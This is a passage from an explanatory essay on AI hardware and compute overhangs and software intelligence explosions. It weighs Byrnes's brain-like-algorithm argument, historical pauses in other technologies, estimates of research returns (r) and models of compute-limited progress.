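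Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a similar estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They thought the compute used to train a leading model of the time could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

Memory requirements lower these numbers a great deal. A model stores keys and values for every token in its text, which attention uses to process later tokens. Suppose the model has 80 layers, each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each key or value is a list of 128 two-byte numbers. Each token then takes 80 × 16 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. A copy working with 100,000 tokens needs about 33 gigabytes for these keys and values alone.

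If the cluster consists of B200 chips running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, it has about 13,000 chips and 2.5 million gigabytes of memory. Some of that memory must hold the weights, and the rest has room for about 70,000 copies rather than 5.8 million. Each copy could work faster, at up to 40 tokens per second, because a B200 can read its whole memory about 40 times a second. Even so, the cluster would write only about 3 million tokens per second, a twentieth of what its arithmetic speed would allow.

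All 5.8 million copies would fit if each had 1,000 tokens of text, but an AI researcher limited to 1,000 tokens wouldn't get much done. If three-quarters of the model's attention layers were replaced to make a hybrid, almost four times as many copies would fit with long texts.

### When many copies would cause a jump

The number of copies of an AI system can overstate how much work they do. Eth and Davidson point out that the first AI systems able to do all of AI research might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. They expect this ratio to fall soon afterwards, as methods become more efficient.

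More copies also don't produce proportionally more ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The test covered one narrow task and the agents' results come from a single run, but it suggests that a million copies of the same model may mostly find the same ideas.

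The models that developers already run in large numbers on their clusters matter even more. If a company replaces millions of copies of one model with millions of copies of a slightly better one, it gains only the difference between the two. For the change to be sudden, the new system has to do something important that no earlier system could do at any price. An overhang of copies can therefore increase the effects of a breakthrough, but it doesn't produce the breakthrough.

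### Byrnes's case for a brain-like method

The most radical recent argument for a better-method overhang comes from Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*. Steven Byrnes studies the brain in order to anticipate what AI built on similar principles would be like. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can found companies and invent sciences without outside help, and the language models he knew could not.
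2. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar repeating units. Byrnes regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts almost from scratch.
3. The design has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. It must therefore be fairly simple.
4. Neuroscientists don't know how it works. If one of their theories were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program with human abilities.
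5. So there is a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered.

Byrnes guesses that a system built this way could reach human level and human speed on about one gaming graphics card, and that training it would take a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. He thinks that once the method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in essentially every field, would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research. He estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years at most, and possibly no time if one training run passed both points.

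He compares this to AlphaZero, the program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled person, and very little more to get it far beyond that. He says language models got good quickly by imitating human text, but that relying on imitation also limits how far they can go.

If he is right about the compute, the overhang is already enormous. A commenter on the post estimates the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 x 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 at the time and should cost about $30,000 five years later. The cluster in the copies example would perform that computation in seven hours. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 3,000 times as much.

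### Replies to Byrnes

The cost of a lifetime's computation may also explain why nobody has found the method. Until recently, few researchers could afford even one experiment on that scale. On this view, hardware held back the idea, as it did with convolutional networks. The commenter sees the falling price as a reason to expect new methods in the next five or ten years, but not enough on its own to put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25 percent.

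Another reply is that a new method would start out inefficient and first become useful on a very large cluster. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with far more hardware would use the method to automate large parts of AI research. A gaming card does very roughly 10^14 FLOP per second, so the example cluster is about 100,000 times as fast. If the method became six times as efficient each year, the card would need more than six years to match what the cluster could do at the start. At 60 times a year, it would need almost three. In the meantime, people could notice a series of weaker and more expensive versions.

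Byrnes answers that something has to cause such a delay, and he can't see what. If training needs so little compute, researchers can run huge numbers of experiments and fix the method's faults quickly. His argument is consistent, but nearly all of it depends on the estimate of compute. If training needs more compute than estimated, experiments become expensive, the large laboratories regain their advantage, and progress slows.

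The record of earlier methods supports Byrnes's critics. The transformer helped most where there was already a lot of hardware, and reasoning models needed a strong base model, so neither went from irrelevant to dominant on a small machine. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. His examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

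He also cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that nobody had solved despite a large reward, but that might still have an elegant solution. The proof that Alpöge and Claude found is enormously long, so unless somebody finds a short one, the example doesn't support the idea that hard problems have simple answers. Claude's part in the proof also weakens Byrnes's prediction that language models would only ever be research tools comparable to a search engine.

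Commenters also disagreed about the brain. One cited Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets, and pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer have matched it without clearly beating it, which could mean most gains come from scale. Another replied that the alternatives could all share a flaw in the general approach. Trials of possible successors to the transformer don't settle this, since all the serious candidates are still neural networks trained in broadly similar ways.

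The brain shows that general intelligence is possible on about 20 watts, but not how many chip operations would be needed to imitate a brain or how long people will take to work out the method.

### What happened after pauses in other technologies

Suppose governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban. If chips improve during the ban, developers could train much larger models as soon as it ends, and capability might jump back towards its old trend. Some people conclude that a pause would be more dangerous than steady progress, because society would have less time to adapt to each new level of capability.

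How much hardware would accumulate during a five-year ban depends on which growth rate continues. If the speed of a single chip, rather than speed per dollar, kept improving 1.5-fold a year, each chip would be about 7.6 times as fast after five years. Training compute has recently grown by that much in 17 months. If training budgets also kept growing, so that compute rose 4.3-fold a year, it would grow almost 1,500-fold in five years. But companies would have little reason to keep buying chips for training runs they were not allowed to start. A larger stock of chips also would not replace the five years of algorithmic progress that the ban had prevented.

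For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger searched several hundred graphs for precedents. The graphs came from a database with 135 entries on cost and production and from 21 case studies of technological progress. Heninger wanted cases where something outside a technology stopped its progress, its main input kept improving, and progress then sped up once the obstacle was gone.

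None fitted clearly, but the closest was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and there was little progress from then until 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, almost to the old trend line, before stalling again. Jet engines had been hard for private buyers to get until the late 1950s, and few people were spending much money on fast cars. Heninger suspects that people would have used the new engines sooner in a more important technology.

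In two other cases, progress slowed and then picked up, but the delay was more like waiting for a breakthrough than waiting for a ban to end. Progress in optical cables slowed while engineers worked on a new generation that needed three changes at once. The breakthrough then produced fast growth, which brought the technology back to its earlier trend but not far beyond it. Particle accelerators went through several cycles in which one design reached its limits and another took over.

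Heninger gives several reasons why catch-up growth after a ban is rare. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or to leave other restrictions behind. Investors and talented people move elsewhere. The input may also improve more slowly once an important customer is gone. This last reason applies strongly to AI, which is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for Google's TPUs, whereas record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines.

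Advocates of nuclear power seem to reason in the same way. They hope lighter regulation will cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. If they believed in overhangs, they would extrapolate the 1960s decline in costs to the present and expect reactors to become about a million times cheaper.

The search is evidence against treating an overhang as the normal result of a pause. It is weaker evidence that an overhang is unlikely in AI, because very few technologies have stopped suddenly and then fully restarted while their main input kept improving in between. A short pause by one company, while its rivals keep buying chips, would also avoid most of the obstacles on Heninger's list.

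### Racing ahead to avoid an overhang

People have also used the fear of an overhang to argue for building AI quickly. If the smartest systems always need a large share of the world's hardware, no single discovery can suddenly produce thousands of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in 2023.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to the hardware overhang argument on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next, but far too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that used much of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon made it possible to run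 a thousand faster AIs. They add that when a laboratory finishes training an AI, the large cluster it used becomes free to run many copies, so racing ahead can't prevent this kind of overhang.

Both points seem right, within limits. Using all the available chips today removes only the kind of overhang that builds up during a pause. It doesn't reduce the overhang from hardware that a better method could use more efficiently, and the extra chips that companies buy in a race would increase that overhang. Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares accuse him of inconsistency.

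Their evidence for thresholds is weaker. They note that a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb, which shows that much greater efficiency is physically possible, but not that an AI could find it quickly. Their more basic objection, which doesn't depend on overhang, is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably care about what their designers want, and building stronger systems sooner does not solve that problem.

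### When software progress feeds on itself

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, and this accelerates AI progress while hardware stays roughly fixed. It would exploit a hardware overhang in steps. Each improvement would make the same chips more productive, and the extra output would go into finding the next improvement.

New ideas also get harder to find, which works in the other direction. Eth and Davidson compare the two effects with a single number, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If S is efficiency and R is all the research done so far, then

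S ∝ R^r, or equivalently R ∝ S^(1/r)

Suppose AI systems do all the research and hardware is fixed.

1. Each doubling of S requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The research needed for one doubling is therefore 2^(1/r) times what the previous doubling needed.
2. After each doubling, the same hardware does twice as much research per month.
3. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

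Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. For example, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last if r is 1.5, and 1.35 times as long if r is 0.7. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
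| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.6 months |

Taken literally, the model implies that any r above 1 leads to infinite efficiency in a finite time. In reality r would fall as software approached its physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those are. Eth and Davidson also stress that progress that eventually slows can be fast at first. With r at 0.7, for example, efficiency would grow about 30-fold in the first ten months.

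### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
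| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, very roughly |

Fast software progress doesn't guarantee a high r. Chess programs improved a great deal, but the estimate of r for chess is still below 1 because the effort put into them also grew quickly. The estimate for algorithms in general is a median improvement of 28 percent a year divided by growth of about 7 percent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. Few of those programmers were designing new algorithms, so this estimate means little.

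For AI as a whole, Eth and Davidson raised the estimates to allow for gains that measures of training efficiency miss, such as better prompting and new abilities, which gave a best guess of between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stays fixed. Both adjustments are judgements, and together they determine whether the estimate is above or below the threshold.

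### Experiments on fixed hardware

The range is lower because all these efficiency gains took place while computing power was growing. Researchers could run larger and larger experiments, and each new scale offered easy gains that nobody had been able to look for before. With hardware fixed, these easy gains would soon run out.

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around this. If methods become more efficient, each experiment takes less compute. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and make fewer mistakes in the code. They could also extrapolate from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But such extrapolation is much less reliable when the training recipe changes, as it must in a search for better methods.

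Training time could be another constraint. Frontier training runs take months, and no amount of AI labour makes a fixed cluster faster. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could spend some of their efficiency gains on shorter runs. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a factor of 10 for a stronger model. This trade-off would slow an explosion but might not prevent it.

Scale dependence makes the historical estimates of r too high, because some past gains appeared only when developers had more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees but thinks the effect is small. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 x 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the older methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times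 as efficient. The right test for a world with fixed hardware is to train a model with the new methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is a factor of 2.5.

Davidson's conclusion depends on how companies measure progress. If they compare methods only a few months apart, as he guesses, compute grows little between the two and the bias stays small. A comparison over a decade, such as the one between transformers and LSTMs, would be badly distorted. But even a small bias can matter, because most estimates of r are so close to 1. In his example, r would fall by about a quarter, so an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9, which could change the forecast from an intelligence explosion to progress that fizzles out.

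Cunningham and colleagues show how much worse it could be. The usual model treats capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. They contrast this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T^2 until somebody adds compute. The paper suggests that the real world is less extreme. Developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up, and AI researchers stuck with fixed hardware would look for methods that suit it. We can't tell from the historical data how well that search would go.

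### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI takes over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself, which means that progress would keep speeding up without any more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points from better algorithms) > 1

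The return to research is essentially r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. For the last quantity, they estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points. Each extra point would then have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with what has happened since February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best released models had gained 16 points, and surveyed staff said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

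The result depends heavily on the return to research. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and research inputs still grow threefold, the return rises to about 1.6 and the required gain falls to about 9 percent, the same as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit per point to increase, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. Based on their calculation, the loop was probably not self-sustaining on average over that period, but there is little reason to rule that out for the next year or two. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is compatible with this calculation, because the company also added people and chips.

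Even a loop that sustains itself for a while could stop early, because AI may speed up only some parts of the work or because the software may approach its limits. If a program already runs at half its maximum possible speed, further work can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also consider it plausible that AI systems doing research will be good at improvements that a benchmark can measure and worse at major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations. Progress on existing methods could then accelerate without producing any new idea that AGI may require.

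### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption about research. In their main model, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, and labour makes no difference:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If a laboratory's compute for experiments and for training grow together, halving their growth rate therefore also halves the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and METR's time horizon.

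Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long software tasks with 50 percent reliability by 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that level in 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

The model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, as the paper acknowledges. Better algorithms can make later ones easier to find, for example by reducing the compute that experiments need, but a positive β means that this effect alone cannot keep growth from slowing when E is fixed. Adding AI researchers has no effect either, because the equation doesn't include labour. Including human labour in the equation changes the forecast surprisingly little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would reduce time-horizon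 growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But that calculation still doesn't let AI systems add to the labour supply, and the argument for an explosion depends on their doing so.

In Eth and Davidson's model, progress can explode because AI labour does the research and grows with every improvement. Whitfill's model rules this out because progress depends only on compute for experiments. Real laboratories need both labour and compute, and the outcome depends on how far one can replace the other. Whitfill and a co-author have tried to measure this from changes in the prices of labour and compute, but the result was inconclusive.

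A company could find out more directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI agents in place of some staff, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
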